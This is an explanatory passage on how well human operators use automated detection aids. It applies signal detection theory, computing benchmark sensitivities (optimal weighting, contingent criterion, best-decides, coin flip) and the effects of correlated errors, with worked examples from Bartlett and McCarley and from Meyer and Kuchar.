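# How far human-automation teams fall short of the best combination of operator and aid

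## What the shortfall is and the terms used to measure it

People in many jobs have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether something is there, such as a weapon in a suitcase, a tumour on a scan or an enemy vehicle on a display. Often an automated aid, which is a program or device, makes its own assessment of the case and passes its judgment to the human operator, who makes the final decision. If the operator and the aid make their mistakes on different cases, their two judgments together hold more information than either one, and statistical methods can be used to calculate the accuracy the pair could reach by combining them as well as possible. In experiments, operators usually fall below this accuracy, and the difference is the shortfall.

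In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) had 40 adults at Flinders University in South Australia sort speckled images into two kinds. Working alone, the participants sorted about 84% of the images correctly. An aid that was right 93% of the time raised their accuracy to about 90%. The best possible combination of their own judgments with the aid's yes-or-no answers would have reached about 95%, and always following the aid would have reached about 93%.

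The instructions gave participants the 93% figure for the aid's quality, and after every trial the screen showed whether the answer had been correct. In her doctoral thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, Bartlett (2018) found the same inefficiency when the aid's advice came in several other formats. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found it again in data from 2023, with the largest gaps where the aid was most reliable and where the task was hardest.

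### Signal, noise and evidence

The terms used to measure the shortfall come from signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s and is still the main framework for experiments on the senses. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* describes the basic yes-no experiment. On each trial, the experimenter presents either something faint (a dim pattern, a quiet sound) or nothing, and the participant answers "yes" or "no". The state the participant is trying to detect is the signal, and the other state is noise.

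The labels "signal" and "noise" can be arbitrary. In Bartlett and McCarley's task, a program coloured each pixel of a 256 by 256 image orange or blue. The probability of orange was 0.52 in one kind of image and 0.48 in the other. They counted the mostly orange images as signals and the mostly blue ones as noise, but swapping the labels would have changed nothing.

A program that counted the pixels would almost never make a mistake here, because a four-point difference over some 65,000 pixels is far larger than chance variation. People instead form an impression of how orange the image is, and that impression varies, so some mostly blue images look more orange than some mostly orange ones. Signal detection theory treats the impression as a single number, called the evidence. Over many trials, the evidence follows one bell curve when there is a signal and another when there is only noise, and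 the two curves overlap.

Suppose an operator's evidence averages −1 on noise trials and +1 on signal trials, with a standard deviation of 1 on both. Evidence of +0.5 is about 2.7 times as common on signal trials as on noise trials, so if signals and noise are equally frequent, "signal" is the right answer about 73% of the time. The operator cannot avoid the other 27% of errors by being more careful. The operator can only choose a cutoff, called the criterion, and answer "signal" whenever the evidence exceeds it.

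With the criterion at zero, halfway between the curves, 50 signal trials will give, on average, about 42 correct "signal" answers (hits) and 8 misses. Another 50 noise trials will give about 8 wrong "signal" answers (false alarms) and 42 correct rejections. The hit rate is the share of signal trials that are hits, here 0.84. The false alarm rate is the share of noise trials that are false alarms, here 0.16. Accuracy is 84%.

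### Sensitivity and criterion

An observer can raise the hit rate by answering "signal" more often, but this also raises the false alarm rate. According to Landy, signal detection theory is attractive because an experimenter can use it to estimate separately how well an observer tells the two states apart and how much the observer leans towards answering "signal" or "no signal".

The first quantity is sensitivity, written d' ("d-prime"):

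d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The operator above has d' = 1 − (−1) = 2, which is the distance between the two evidence curves. An observer whose hit and false alarm rates are both 0.30 has d' = 0, which is chance performance, while a d' of 5 is close to perfect.

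The second quantity is the criterion, c:

c = −0.5 × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

For the same operator c = −0.5 × [1 + (−1)] = 0, which is unbiased. A negative c is liberal, meaning that the observer answers "signal" on weak evidence, and a positive c is conservative. (Bartlett and McCarley's archived manuscript has a minus sign inside the brackets where the formula first appears. That must be a misprint, since c would then be nothing but d' halved with its sign reversed.)

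Moving the criterion of this one operator, with d' fixed at 2 and signals on half the trials, gives the following.

| Criterion | c | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | −0.5 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2 | 81% |
| Unbiased | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 2 | 84% |
| Conservative | +0.5 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 2 | 81% |
| Very conservative | +1 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 2 | 74% |

The second and fourth observers have equally good eyes, although the fourth might seem to have worse ones judging by the last column alone. Bias is not necessarily a fault. Zero is the best setting here only because signals and noise are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious. If 93 trials in 100 contained a signal, the operator ought to be quite liberal. This matters for aided decisions because a signal is very likely on trials where a good aid raises an alarm.

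Working alone, Bartlett and McCarley's participants averaged a hit rate of 0.82 and a false alarm rate of 0.14. Those rates give a d' of 2.0 and a c of +0.08, so they were very slightly conservative. With the aid, the rates were 0.90 and 0.10, which give a d' of about 2.6.

The shortfall can be stated in d' or in percentage points, and the same shortfall can look larger in one unit than in the other. For an unbiased observer, a d' of 2 means 84% correct, 3 means 93% and 4 means 98%, so each further unit of d' adds fewer points. Even a drop of five points, from 95% to 90%, doubles the number of errors. Bartlett and McCarley pooled three experiments and estimated the gap at 0.69 d' against the best use of a yes-or-no aid. The gap was 1.00 d' against the best use of an aid that also reports how strong its evidence is, which is about as large as the difference between their participants and the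 aid.

In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley presents the benchmarks as help with cost-benefit analysis. If a buyer expects an aid to raise operators' performance from 84% to 95%, and it rises only to 90%, the buyer gets about half the improvement they paid for.

### The aid's judgment and its reliability

The same measures apply to the aid. The one in Bartlett and McCarley's experiments was a simulation that never examined the images at all. On each trial a program drew a number from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1.5 if the image was mostly orange and on −1.5 if it was mostly blue. If the number was above zero the aid's answer was "orange", otherwise "blue". The centres are 3 apart, so the aid's d' was 3, and with its cutoff in the middle it was right 93% of the time. (Participants read a cover story in which they were geologists sorting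 a fictional mineral and the aid was testing the samples' chemistry.)

An answer of this kind is a binary judgment, either "signal" or "no signal". It loses information, because readings of 0.1 and 2.9 both come out as "orange" although the second is far more trustworthy. In two of the three experiments, the screen also showed the strength of the reading, as in "Aid judges: Orange 2.14". Many real alarms give even less than a binary judgment, since they sound for "signal" and stay silent for "no signal", so the operator has to treat silence as the answer.

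Reliability is the share of trials on which the aid's judgment is correct, and on its own it can mislead. If only 7 trials in 100 contained a signal, a broken alarm that never sounded would be 93% reliable. The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on the base rate, which is the share of trials that contain a signal. When half the trials contain a signal, alarms from the working aid described earlier are right 93% of the time. When one trial in 100 does, they are right only about 12% of the time, because false alarms from the many noise trials far outnumber correct alarms. Parasuraman and Riley, in a 1997 paper on how people use automation, argued that designers often fail to consider the base rate when they decide how readily an alarm should sound, and that the resulting false alarms are a common reason why people stop heeding it.

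The standard case here is an unbiased operator with d' = 2 and an unbiased aid with d' = 3, with signals on half the trials. Alone, the operator is right 84% of the time and the aid 93%. These conditions are close to those of the 2017 experiments, and they avoid the effects of rare signals. The operator and the aid are also assumed to err independently, so an image that fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the other.

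### Compliance, reliance, disuse and misuse

An operator can respond well to an aid's alarms and badly to its silences, or the reverse. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) gave students a visual detection task, modelled on running a production line, with a binary warning indicator. The students adjusted only partly to how valid the warnings were, and kept responding to worthless ones until the end of the experiment. The results led him to suggest that trust in a warning system might have two dimensions. Meyer's later paper, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, analyses warning systems in terms of these dimensions.

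Compliance is acting on the aid's "signal" judgment, and reliance is accepting its "no signal" judgment or its silence. A baggage screener complies by opening a bag when the alarm sounds and relies on the aid by letting a bag through when it doesn't. The experiment in *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* supports treating the two as separate but related.

How often operators agree with the aid is a poor measure of how well they use it. In the standard case, an operator who ignored the aid would still answer "signal" on about 80% of the trials where the aid did, because both are usually right. The best possible operator would do so on about 97% of them, overruling the aid only when the image looked strongly like noise. These two rates are 17 points apart, so an agreement rate of 85%, which sounds cooperative, is closer to ignoring the aid than to using it ideally.

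Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglecting or underusing it "disuse". Their "overreliance" covers too much trust of any sort, whether in alarms or in silences, so it is broader than reliance in Meyer's sense. For a detection aid, the two terms can be defined more precisely, because there is a best weight to give its judgments. Disuse is giving them less than that weight and misuse is giving them more, in the extreme case by following the aid uncritically.

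In the standard case, an operator who gives the aid no weight scores 84%, one who copies it on every trial scores 93%, and the best combination scores 95%. Giving the aid too much weight therefore lowers the score by at most two points, so a laboratory score of 90% must come from giving it too little weight or from combining the two judgments erratically. With a poor aid, too much weight is the greater risk. Copying an aid whose d' is 1 would lower this operator's score from 84% to 69%.

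### Where the question came from

The problem predates the automation that now makes it urgent. In 1964 Pollack and Madans studied two simple rules for combining the answers of two detectors. Under the first, the team answers "signal" if either member does, and under the second, only if both do. Neither rule is efficient, but according to Bartlett and McCarley, the aided participants in 1964 did not match either one.

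In 1985 Robinson and Sorkin analyzed computer-assisted detection, in which the aid answers first and the operator then judges the case knowing that answer. They proposed that the operator keeps two criteria, a liberal one after "signal" from the aid and a conservative one after "no signal", and they worked out where a perfectly rational operator would set them. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, had in mind flight decks, automated factories and power plant control rooms, where a person watches a process and an automatic monitor alerts them.

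The other half of the benchmark came from hearing research. A listener often has to detect a sound whose parts arrive in several partly correlated channels, and Sorkin and Dai (1993), in *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection*, treated this as a problem for a group, with a separate observer on each channel. Sorkin and Dai (1994), in *Signal-Detection Analysis of the Ideal Group*, gave equations for the best detection performance any group can achieve. This depends on the number of members, each member's sensitivity, and how correlated their observations are. Sorkin and Dai had juries and committees in mind, but the equations also apply when a member is a machine, so the ideal performance of a group of two is the ceiling for an operator and an aid.

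## Calculating the best possible performance and the weaker yardsticks

A group can reach Sorkin and Dai's ceiling only if every member reports how strong its evidence is, not just its yes-or-no decision. Some automated aids do this, but many only answer yes or no, which gives the team a lower ceiling however well the operator uses the aid. Researchers also compare real teams with several simpler rules that waste some of the information and so set lower benchmarks.

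These calculations all start from the operator's d' and the aid's d', which are 2 and 3 in the standard case, with signals on half the trials and independent errors. If the operator and aid tend to err on the same cases, the ceilings are lower, and if signals are rare, the criteria change. Each calculation gives a single d' for the team. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, call this the effective sensitivity, meaning the d' of a lone detector that would perform as well as the pair.

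### When the aid reports how strong its evidence is

Suppose that on one trial the operator's impression is −0.8, which points to noise, while the aid's reading is +0.4, which points to signal. To weigh them against each other, the operator needs to convert both to the same unit, and the natural one is odds.

The ratio of the heights of the operator's two evidence curves at a value x gives the odds that x came from a signal. If the curves have a standard deviation of 1 and centres at −d'/2 and +d'/2, this ratio is e^(d'x). The operator's impression of −0.8 therefore gives odds of e^(−1.6) = 0.20, or five to one in favour of noise. The aid's reading of +0.4 gives odds of e^(1.2) = 3.3 in favour of signal. Because the errors are independent, the operator can multiply the two odds to get about 0.67, or three to two in favour of noise. "No signal" is the better answer, and it will be right about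 60% of the time.

Multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms, and the logarithms here are 2 × (operator's impression) and 3 × (aid's reading). The best decision variable is therefore

Z = 2 × (operator's impression) + 3 × (aid's reading)

and the operator should answer "signal" whenever Z is above zero. This is why the weights go with d'. A reading of a given size means more when it comes from a detector whose two curves lie further apart: +1 from the aid is worth odds of 20 to 1, and +1 from the operator only about 7 to 1.

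Z has two bell curves of its own. On signal trials it averages 2 × 1 + 3 × 1.5 = 6.5, and on noise trials −6.5, so the centres are 13 apart. The variances of independent quantities add, which gives 2² + 3² = 13 and a standard deviation of 3.61. The distance between the centres in standard deviations is then 13 / 3.61 = 3.61. In general,

d' (optimal weighting) = √(d'operator² + d'aid²)

which in the standard case is √(4 + 9) = 3.61, or 96.4% correct. An operator with a d' of 2 thus adds only 0.61 to an aid with a d' of 3.

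The archived manuscript of Bartlett and McCarley's 2017 paper omits the squares from this formula. As printed, the formula gives √(2 + 3) = 2.24, which is worse than the aid alone and worse than the roughly 2.6 that participants achieved with the aid. The gaps reported in the manuscript make sense only if the calculation included the squares, so the error is in the printing.

The weights don't have to be exact. An operator who gives the aid three times the weight of their own impression, instead of one and a half times, still gets a d' of 3.48. Bad weighting alone would lower the team's d' to 2.6 only if the operator weighted their own impression about four and a half times as heavily as the aid's reading.

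A simpler version of the strategy, equal weighting, is to add the two readings as they stand. The centres are then 2 + 3 = 5 apart, the standard deviation is √2, and

d' (equal weighting) = (d'operator + d'aid) / √2

which is 3.54, or 96.1% correct. An operator who weights equally doesn't need to know which of the two is better. In the standard case that ignorance costs next to nothing, but it costs more as the two detectors grow further apart. If the operator's d' were 1 and the aid's still 3, equal weighting would give 2.83, and the aid would do better by itself. The break-even point comes where the weaker detector has about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity (√2 − 1, to be exact), so for an aid with a d' of 3 it comes at an operator d' of 1.24.

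Pairs of people seem to behave much like this. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) showed two people a pair of brief displays, each with six striped patches in a circle, and asked which display contained a patch of slightly higher contrast. Each person answered alone, and if they disagreed, they talked until they had a joint answer. Fifteen pairs of roughly equal sensitivity did better together than their better member did alone. The experimenters then secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials. The benefit disappeared, and when one partner had less than about 40% of the other's sensitivity, most pairs did worse than the better partner alone. The equal weighting formula predicted these results well, while optimal weighting overestimated how well the unequal pairs would do.

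Their explanation is that partners can tell each other how confident they are, but confidence combines how strong the evidence looked with how good the observer is. A strong impression from a poor observer counts as much as one from a good observer. An operator with an aid could in principle avoid this problem, because someone can test the aid and tell the operator how good it is.

### When the aid answers only yes or no

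A yes-or-no aid gives the same "signal" answer for a reading of 0.1, which corresponds to odds of 1.35 to 1, and a reading of 2, which corresponds to odds of about 400 to 1. The operator can only weight every "signal" answer by the average reliability of such answers and adjust their own criterion to match. This is Robinson and Sorkin's contingent criterion model. The operator's own impression keeps its full detail because it doesn't have to be communicated.

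*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to the 2025 article by Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues, sets out the three steps of the calculation in full.

Step one is to turn the aid's answer into odds. The aid in the standard case is right on 93.3% of trials, so after it answers "signal" the probability of a signal is 0.933. The ideal bias, written β, is the odds against a signal at that point:

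β = (1 − 0.933) / 0.933 = 0.072

After "no signal" the probability of a signal is 0.067, and β is 14.

Step two is to find the impression at which the operator's own evidence exactly cancels those odds. The operator's evidence at x is worth odds of e^(d'x), so the cancelling point is

c = ln(β) / d'

After "signal" this is −2.64 / 2 = −1.32, and after "no signal" it is +1.32. In words, once the aid has answered "signal", the operator should agree unless the image looks more like noise than an average noise image does. (Noise images average −1.)

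Step three is to work out how often the operator will now be right, which means mixing the trials on which the aid is right with those on which it is wrong. Take the signal trials. On 93.3% of them the aid answers "signal", the operator's criterion is at −1.32, and 99.0% of the operator's impressions fall above it. On the other 6.7% the aid has missed the signal, the criterion is at +1.32, and only 37.5% of impressions fall above it. So

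hit rate = 0.933 × 0.990 + 0.067 × 0.375 = 0.949

On noise trials the same reasoning gives

false alarm rate = 0.067 × 0.625 + 0.933 × 0.010 = 0.051

and converting these rates in the usual way gives d' = 1.63 − (−1.63), or 3.27 before rounding. The team is right on 94.9% of trials. (The archived manuscript has a slip here too. In the formula for the false alarm rate, the share of noise trials on which the aid is right appears as one minus the operator's false alarm rate, where it should be one minus the aid's. In the standard case this changes the answer only from 3.27 to 3.26.)

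Over 100 trials, the aid alone makes about 6.7 errors. The best possible operator catches 2.5 of them but wrongly overrules the aid about once, for a net gain of 1.6 correct answers over copying the aid. No operator with this eyesight and this aid can do better on average.

To reach the best possible performance, operators have to know how far to trust each of the aid's two answers and how good their own perception is, and hold two criteria steady from trial to trial. They don't have to do any arithmetic, and practice with feedback might in principle lead them to the right settings.

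If a miss were twice as bad as a false alarm, both criteria in the standard case would move down by 0.35, to −1.67 and +0.97, and the distance between them would stay at 2.64. Meyer and Kuchar, citing work by Murrell from 1977, point out that the best distance depends only on how good the aid is, not on the costs or the operator's sensitivity. This is true when the distance is in log odds. On the scale of the operator's impressions, it has to be divided by d', so an operator with a d' of 1 should move the criterion twice as far as one with a d' of 2, which makes sense because a less sensitive operator should rely more on the aid.

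The table shows what happens in the standard case when the operator moves the criterion in the right direction but by the wrong amount.

| Criterion after "signal" / "no signal" | Share of the best shift | d' | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 (ignores the aid) | 0 | 2.00 | 84.1% |
| −0.33 / +0.33 | one quarter | 2.54 | 89.8% |
| −0.66 / +0.66 | one half | 2.95 | 93.0% |
| −1.32 / +1.32 | all of it | 3.27 | 94.9% |
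| −2.64 / +2.64 | double | 3.05 | 93.6% |
| always copies the aid | unlimited | 3.00 | 93.3% |

Moving half as far as one should loses 0.31 and leaves the pair slightly worse than the aid alone, while moving twice as far loses 0.21.

### How much a second judgment can add

Going through the three steps for every combination of operator and aid is tedious, so Meyer and Kuchar looked for a shortcut. For a range of operator and aid sensitivities, they set the operator's two criteria to their best values and then moved the aid's own cutoff until the effective d' was as high as it would go. They then fitted a formula to the results:

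d' ≈ √(d'operator² + d'aid² − 0.3 × d'operator × d'aid)

This is the optimal weighting formula with a deduction for the information lost when the aid reduces its reading to yes or no. They report that it accounts for 99.7% of the variation in their computed values. In the standard case it gives √(4 + 9 − 1.8) = 3.35.

That is 0.08 higher than the step-by-step answer. The gap arises because the formula is a slightly loose fit, not because of the aid's cutoff, since an unbiased aid already has the best cutoff when signals and noise are equally common. Applied to an unbiased aid, the three-step method reproduces all of the worked values that Meyer and Kuchar give in their text: about 1.3 when the operator and aid both have a d' of 1, 1.08 when the aid's d' drops to 0.5, and 2.06 when it rises to 2. The formula gives 1.30, 1.05 and 2.10 for the same pairs.

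The looseness matters more in two situations. First, when one detector's d' is less than 30% of the other's, the formula gives a value below that of the better detector alone, which can't be right, since the operator could always follow the better one. Second, the formula doesn't account for a biased cutoff in the aid. Suppose the aid in the standard case required stronger evidence before answering "signal", so that its hit rate fell to 0.84 and its false alarm rate to 0.02. Its d' would still be 3 and the formula would still give 3.35, but the three steps give a ceiling of about 3.1. It is safer to use the three steps, which fit in a few spreadsheet cells, and to keep the formula for rough planning.

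More importantly, the gains are small. Two detectors with a d' of 1 are each right 69% of the time and can reach 74% together. When one has a d' of 1 and the other a d' of 2, the best possible combination is right 84.8% of the time, against 84.1% for the better one alone. According to Meyer and Kuchar, the benefits are largest when the operator and the aid are about equally sensitive, and there is little point in combining them when their sensitivities are far apart.

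The possible losses are large. An operator with a d' of 2 and a poor aid with a d' of 1 could reach 2.16 together, but if the operator moves the criterion three times as far as the aid deserves, their joint d' falls to 1.76, which is worse than the operator alone. With a good aid, the risk is moving the criterion too little. In the standard case, moving it less than a little over half the proper distance makes the pair perform worse than the aid alone. Meyer and Kuchar conclude that introducing a valid aid can lower performance, and so can adding a person to a system that already detects well. They advise designers to check for both before assuming that more information must help.

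In the standard case, the best use of the yes-or-no aid raises accuracy by only 1.6 points over the aid alone, but it removes 23% of the errors the aid would have made. With the graded aid, the best operator removes nearly half of those errors. Whether these gains are small depends on how serious an error is, and someone screening for tumours might reasonably want a 23% reduction. Meyer and Kuchar also acknowledge that an aid may be useful in other ways, such as making the task less tiring or helping operators keep track of the situation, which d' does not measure.

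### Rules that waste information

The contingent criterion model makes a definite prediction only when its criteria are optimal, because badly placed criteria could be anywhere. Bartlett and McCarley give this as their reason for also testing a set of cruder rules, each of which predicts a single figure from the two detectors' unaided performance. A designer could therefore forecast what an aid will achieve by using whichever rule best matches the performance of real teams.

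These rules use only the yes-or-no answers of the operator and aid, and they differ only in how they settle disagreements. In the standard case, the operator and aid will on average both be right on 78.5 of 100 trials and both be wrong on 1.1. They disagree on the remaining 20.4, with the aid right on 14.8 and the operator on 5.6.

Under the **best-decides** rule, the more sensitive of the two makes every decision. Here that is the aid, so its answer is used in all 20.4 disagreements, giving a d' of 3.00 and 93.3% correct answers. The operator only has to know which of the two is better, and then either always ignore the aid or always copy it. Bahrami and colleagues introduced the rule as the "behaviour and feedback" model, reasoning that two partners who learn the right answer after each trial will gradually work out which of them to follow.

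If signals and noise are equally common and both kinds of error are equally serious, no rule that uses only the two yes-or-no answers can beat the best-decides rule. Shapley and Grofman showed in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy* that a group of independent yes-or-no voters does best when each vote is weighted in proportion to the log of the voter's odds of being right. The aid's weight is ln(0.933 / 0.067) = 2.64 and the operator's is ln(0.841 / 0.159) = 1.67. With only two voters, the heavier vote always decides the outcome, which is the best-decides rule. The contingent criterion exceeds 3.00 only because the operator overrules the aid when their own impression is strong enough.

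The best-decides rule has a special status among the yardsticks because a team that falls below it would improve if the better detector, whether the operator or the aid, worked alone.

**Probability matching.** The operator defers to the aid with a probability equal to the aid's reliability, and otherwise goes with their own answer. With a reliability of 0.93,

hit rate = 0.93 × 0.933 + 0.07 × 0.841 = 0.927

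and the false alarm rate is 0.073, which gives a d' of 2.90 and 92.7% correct. The rule borrows from a habit that psychologists have documented in guessing games. If one of two lamps lights on 70% of trials, always betting on that lamp wins 70% of the time, but people often bet on it about 70% of the time, which wins only 58%. Bartlett and McCarley note that people do something similar with automated aids when they can't see the raw data for themselves. The cost is small here because 0.93 is close to 1, and with a less reliable aid it would be larger.

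**Coin flip.** When the operator and the aid disagree, the team picks one of the two answers at random. The team's hit rate is then the average of the two hit rates, (0.841 + 0.933) / 2 = 0.887, and its false alarm rate is 0.113. That gives a d' of 2.42 and 88.7% correct. Bahrami and colleagues proposed this rule for partners who share only their decisions and don't know which of them is better. They predict the team's d' by averaging the two sensitivities, which would give 2.50 here, and treat the result as an upper bound. Bartlett and McCarley average the hit rates and the false alarm rates before converting to d', which gives the slightly lower 2.42.

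In both coin flip and probability matching, the operator adopts the aid's answer on some trials and ignores it on the rest. The two differ only in the proportion of trials on which the operator adopts the aid's answer. A proportion of zero gives the operator's own performance of 2.00, and a proportion of one gives the aid's 3.00.

**"No" only if both say no.** This is the rule from Pollack and Madans in which a "signal" answer from either party is enough. The team misses a signal only when both of them miss it:

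hit rate = 1 − (0.159 × 0.067) = 0.989

If the team says "signal" whenever either the operator or the aid does, it also raises a false alarm whenever either of them does, so its false alarm rate is 1 − (0.841 × 0.933) = 0.215. The resulting d' is 2.30 + 0.79 = 3.09. Saying "signal" only when both do swaps the miss and false alarm rates and gives the same d'.

Always answering "signal" when the operator and aid disagree gives a d' of 3.09, slightly better than the aid's 3. An aid with a d' of 3 that was liberal enough to catch 98.9% of signals would raise false alarms on 24.3% of noise trials, against 21.5% for the pair. But the rule is right on only 88.7% of trials, well below the aid's 93.3%, because it is so biased towards "signal". This is exactly the accuracy of the coin flip, because in the standard case half the disagreements fall on signal trials, so both rules settle half of them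 correctly. Their d' values differ by 0.67 only because the coin flip adds randomness, while the other rule always gives the same answer in a disagreement. Where misses and false alarms are equally harmful, a manager should judge the rule by its accuracy of 88.7%.

One of Bahrami's experiments resembles the situation of an operator with a yes-or-no aid. Fourteen pairs could share their choices but not talk. When they disagreed, a computer picked one of the two at random to make the final decision, and both then learned the right answer. The pairs did no better than their better member, as the best-decides rule predicts. However, the person deciding still had their own impression, the partner's answer and plenty of feedback about how good that partner was. The contingent criterion requires nothing more, and for two equally sensitive observers Meyer and Kuchar's formula allows a gain of about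 30% over either one alone. People seem to leave some of the available accuracy unused with a human partner too, at least when the partner can only answer yes or no.

### The values side by side

The table gives every benchmark for the standard case, from the highest d' to the lowest.

| Rule | What the operator does | d' | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Adds the aid's reading to their own impression, weighted by d' | 3.61 | 96.4% |
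| Equal weighting | Adds the two as they stand | 3.54 | 96.1% |
| Optimal contingent criterion, Meyer and Kuchar's approximation | As in the next row | 3.35 | 95.3% |
| Optimal contingent criterion, exact | Uses the best criterion for each of the aid's two answers | 3.27 | 94.9% |
| "No" only if both say no | Answers "signal" if either party does | 3.09 | 88.7% |
| Best-decides | Copies the aid, which is the better detector | 3.00 | 93.3% |
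| Probability matching | Defers to the aid on 93% of trials | 2.90 | 92.7% |
| Coin flip | Settles disagreements at random | 2.42 | 88.7% |
| No aid | Relies on their own impression | 2.00 | 84.1% |

The range in d' from copying the aid to using it perfectly is narrow, at 0.27 if the aid only answers yes or no and 0.61 if it reports its evidence. An experiment therefore has to measure d' fairly precisely to tell neighbouring rules apart. Probability matching and best-decides differ by only 0.10.

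The order can also change with the sensitivity of the operator and the aid. Equal weighting drops below best-decides once the operator's d' is under 1.24, as calculated above, and coin flip gets relatively better as the two detectors become more alike. A researcher therefore has to recalculate the predictions for each operator and aid rather than reuse the figures in this table.

### Matching the ceiling to the aid

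The right ceiling is optimal weighting if the aid shows a continuous reading, and the optimal contingent criterion if it gives only a yes-or-no answer or an alarm that sounds or stays silent. In the standard case the two ceilings differ by 0.34, and the difference comes entirely from how much information the aid gives. An operator who used a yes-or-no aid perfectly would score 3.27, but a researcher who compared that score with the optimal-weighting ceiling of 3.61 would wrongly blame the operator for the difference.

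In Bartlett and McCarley's second experiment, the aid gave only its binary judgment, and participants fell 0.98 short of optimal weighting but 0.65 short of the optimal contingent criterion. Bartlett and McCarley say that optimal weighting performance is out of reach with such an aid. About a third of the 0.98 gap would therefore have remained even if every participant had made the best possible decisions, which could have recovered only the other 0.65.

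The opposite mistake is to judge users of a graded aid by the contingent criterion. By that standard, an operator who scored a d' of 3.27 with an aid that displayed its readings would look flawless, but would still be a third of a unit below the best possible score.

Aids that report in a few steps fall between yes-or-no aids and those that show a continuous reading. Suppose the aid in the standard case gave four answers, "probably" and "almost certainly" for each of signal and noise, by dividing its readings at −1, 0 and +1. The three-step method still works, with four criteria instead of two. The operator should use criteria of ±0.69 after the "probably" answers and ±2.36 after the "almost certainly" ones, which gives a ceiling of 3.50. The extra step of confidence recovers most of the performance lost by reducing a continuous reading to yes or no, so a designer who can't display a continuous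 reading, or who suspects that operators won't read one, doesn't have to give up much.

Optimal weighting also requires knowledge that operators may not have. Bartlett and McCarley told participants in the graded conditions only that a higher number meant the aid was more likely to be right. They did not tell them that a reading of 1 meant odds of 20 to 1, or that a reading of 2 meant about 400 to 1. Participants could have learned some of this from the feedback after each trial, but it would have taken many trials. The ceiling of 3.61 correctly measures the information on the screen, but it is a harsher standard for the operator than 3.27, because someone with a yes-or-no aid needs to learn only how often each of its two answers is right, and the instructions supplied the 93% figure.

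## Checking the assumptions behind the benchmark

The ceilings of 3.61 and 3.27 in the standard case depend on several conditions. The operator and the aid must err independently, the evidence for signal and noise must follow bell curves of equal width, and the operator must see as well with the aid as without it. Signals must be as common as noise, misses must be as serious as false alarms, and the operator must know how good the aid is. Bartlett and McCarley could arrange most of these conditions in a laboratory. Someone measuring a shortfall in a hospital or a control room usually can't, and has to work out how far the ceiling moves when a condition fails.

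### Errors on the same cases

A radiologist and a program that read the same scan may both struggle with a faint tumour behind a rib. The strength of their tendency to err on the same cases is the correlation, ρ, between the operator's impression and the aid's reading, calculated separately for signal trials and for noise trials. (Over all trials together, any two competent detectors correlate, because both respond to the signal.) For an aid that reports its evidence, the best possible d' becomes

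d'² = (d'operator² + d'aid² − 2ρ × d'operator × d'aid) / (1 − ρ²)

which is the optimal weighting formula again when ρ = 0. The best weights change too. The operator's impression should get a weight of d'operator − ρ × d'aid, and the aid's reading a weight of d'aid − ρ × d'operator. In the standard case with ρ = 0.5, these are 0.5 and 2, so the ideal operator weights the aid four times as heavily as their own impression, instead of one and a half times.

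| Correlation | Best possible d' | Correct | Share of the aid's errors that the operator would also make alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.61 | 96.4% | 16% |
| 0.25 | 3.27 | 94.9% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3.06 | 93.7% | 49% |
| 0.67 | 3.00 | 93.3% | 64% |

A correlation of 0.25 lowers the ceiling as much as reducing the aid's reading to yes or no. At two thirds, the operator's impression adds no information, because for any given reading from the aid it averages two thirds of that reading on signal and noise trials alike. Above two thirds, the ceiling given by the formula rises again (3.40 at ρ = 0.9), because an ideal operator would subtract their own impression from the aid's reading to cancel the noise the two share. Nobody is likely to do that, so 3.00 is a sensible ceiling for any higher correlation.

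The last column suggests a check. An investigator can have operators judge, without help, cases that the aid has also judged, and count how often they make the same mistakes as the aid. But a good aid makes few mistakes. The standard aid would make about 20 in 300 cases, which makes it hard to tell a rate of 30% from one of 49%. If the aid reports graded readings and the operators rate their confidence, the investigator can instead correlate the two over all 300 cases.

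Researchers have known about this problem from the start. Sorkin and Woods modelled the operator and the automatic monitor as observing partially correlated channels, and Meyer and Kuchar say their own estimates of the maximum benefit are probably too high because they assume uncorrelated information. In *The Effects of Correlation and Response Bias in Alerted Monitor Displays*, Elvers and Elrif (1997) had people monitor a system with an automated alarm while doing a tracking task. The person and the alarm received information that was independent, partly independent or dependent. The pair's sensitivity fell as the information became more dependent, and the alarm's benefits did not always outweigh its drawbacks. Elvers and Elrif thought the more dependent conditions were probably closer to real life.

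Correlation might also change how people use an aid. Researchers tested this in an experiment published in the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's 2022 proceedings. Participants did a detection task with numerical evidence, with and without an aid, and their observations were either correlated with the aid's or not. The contingent criterion model described performance accurately in both conditions, and correlation had no effect on how efficiently participants used the aid. This is compatible with Elvers and Elrif's result if efficiency means performance relative to what the information allows, as it usually does in this literature. The experiment suggests that the ceiling needs correcting for correlation but the model of the operator doesn't, although one experiment is limited evidence for that conclusion.

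Correlation between the errors also makes some shortfalls less certain than others. In the standard case, a team that scores 3.05 is 0.56 below optimal weighting if the errors are independent, but it has reached the ceiling if ρ is 0.5. A team that scores 2.6 has a real loss of at least 0.4 at any correlation, because the operator could have copied the aid and scored 3.00. In Bartlett and McCarley's pooled data, participants fell 0.29 short of the better of the two detectors, and correlation cannot explain that part of their gap. The size of the rest depends on the errors being independent, which their simulated aid guaranteed because it never examined the images.

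### Unequal curves and mixed criteria

Real signals vary in strength. For example, some tumours are obvious and others barely visible, so the evidence may vary more on signal trials than on noise trials. If it does, d' is not a fixed property of the observer.

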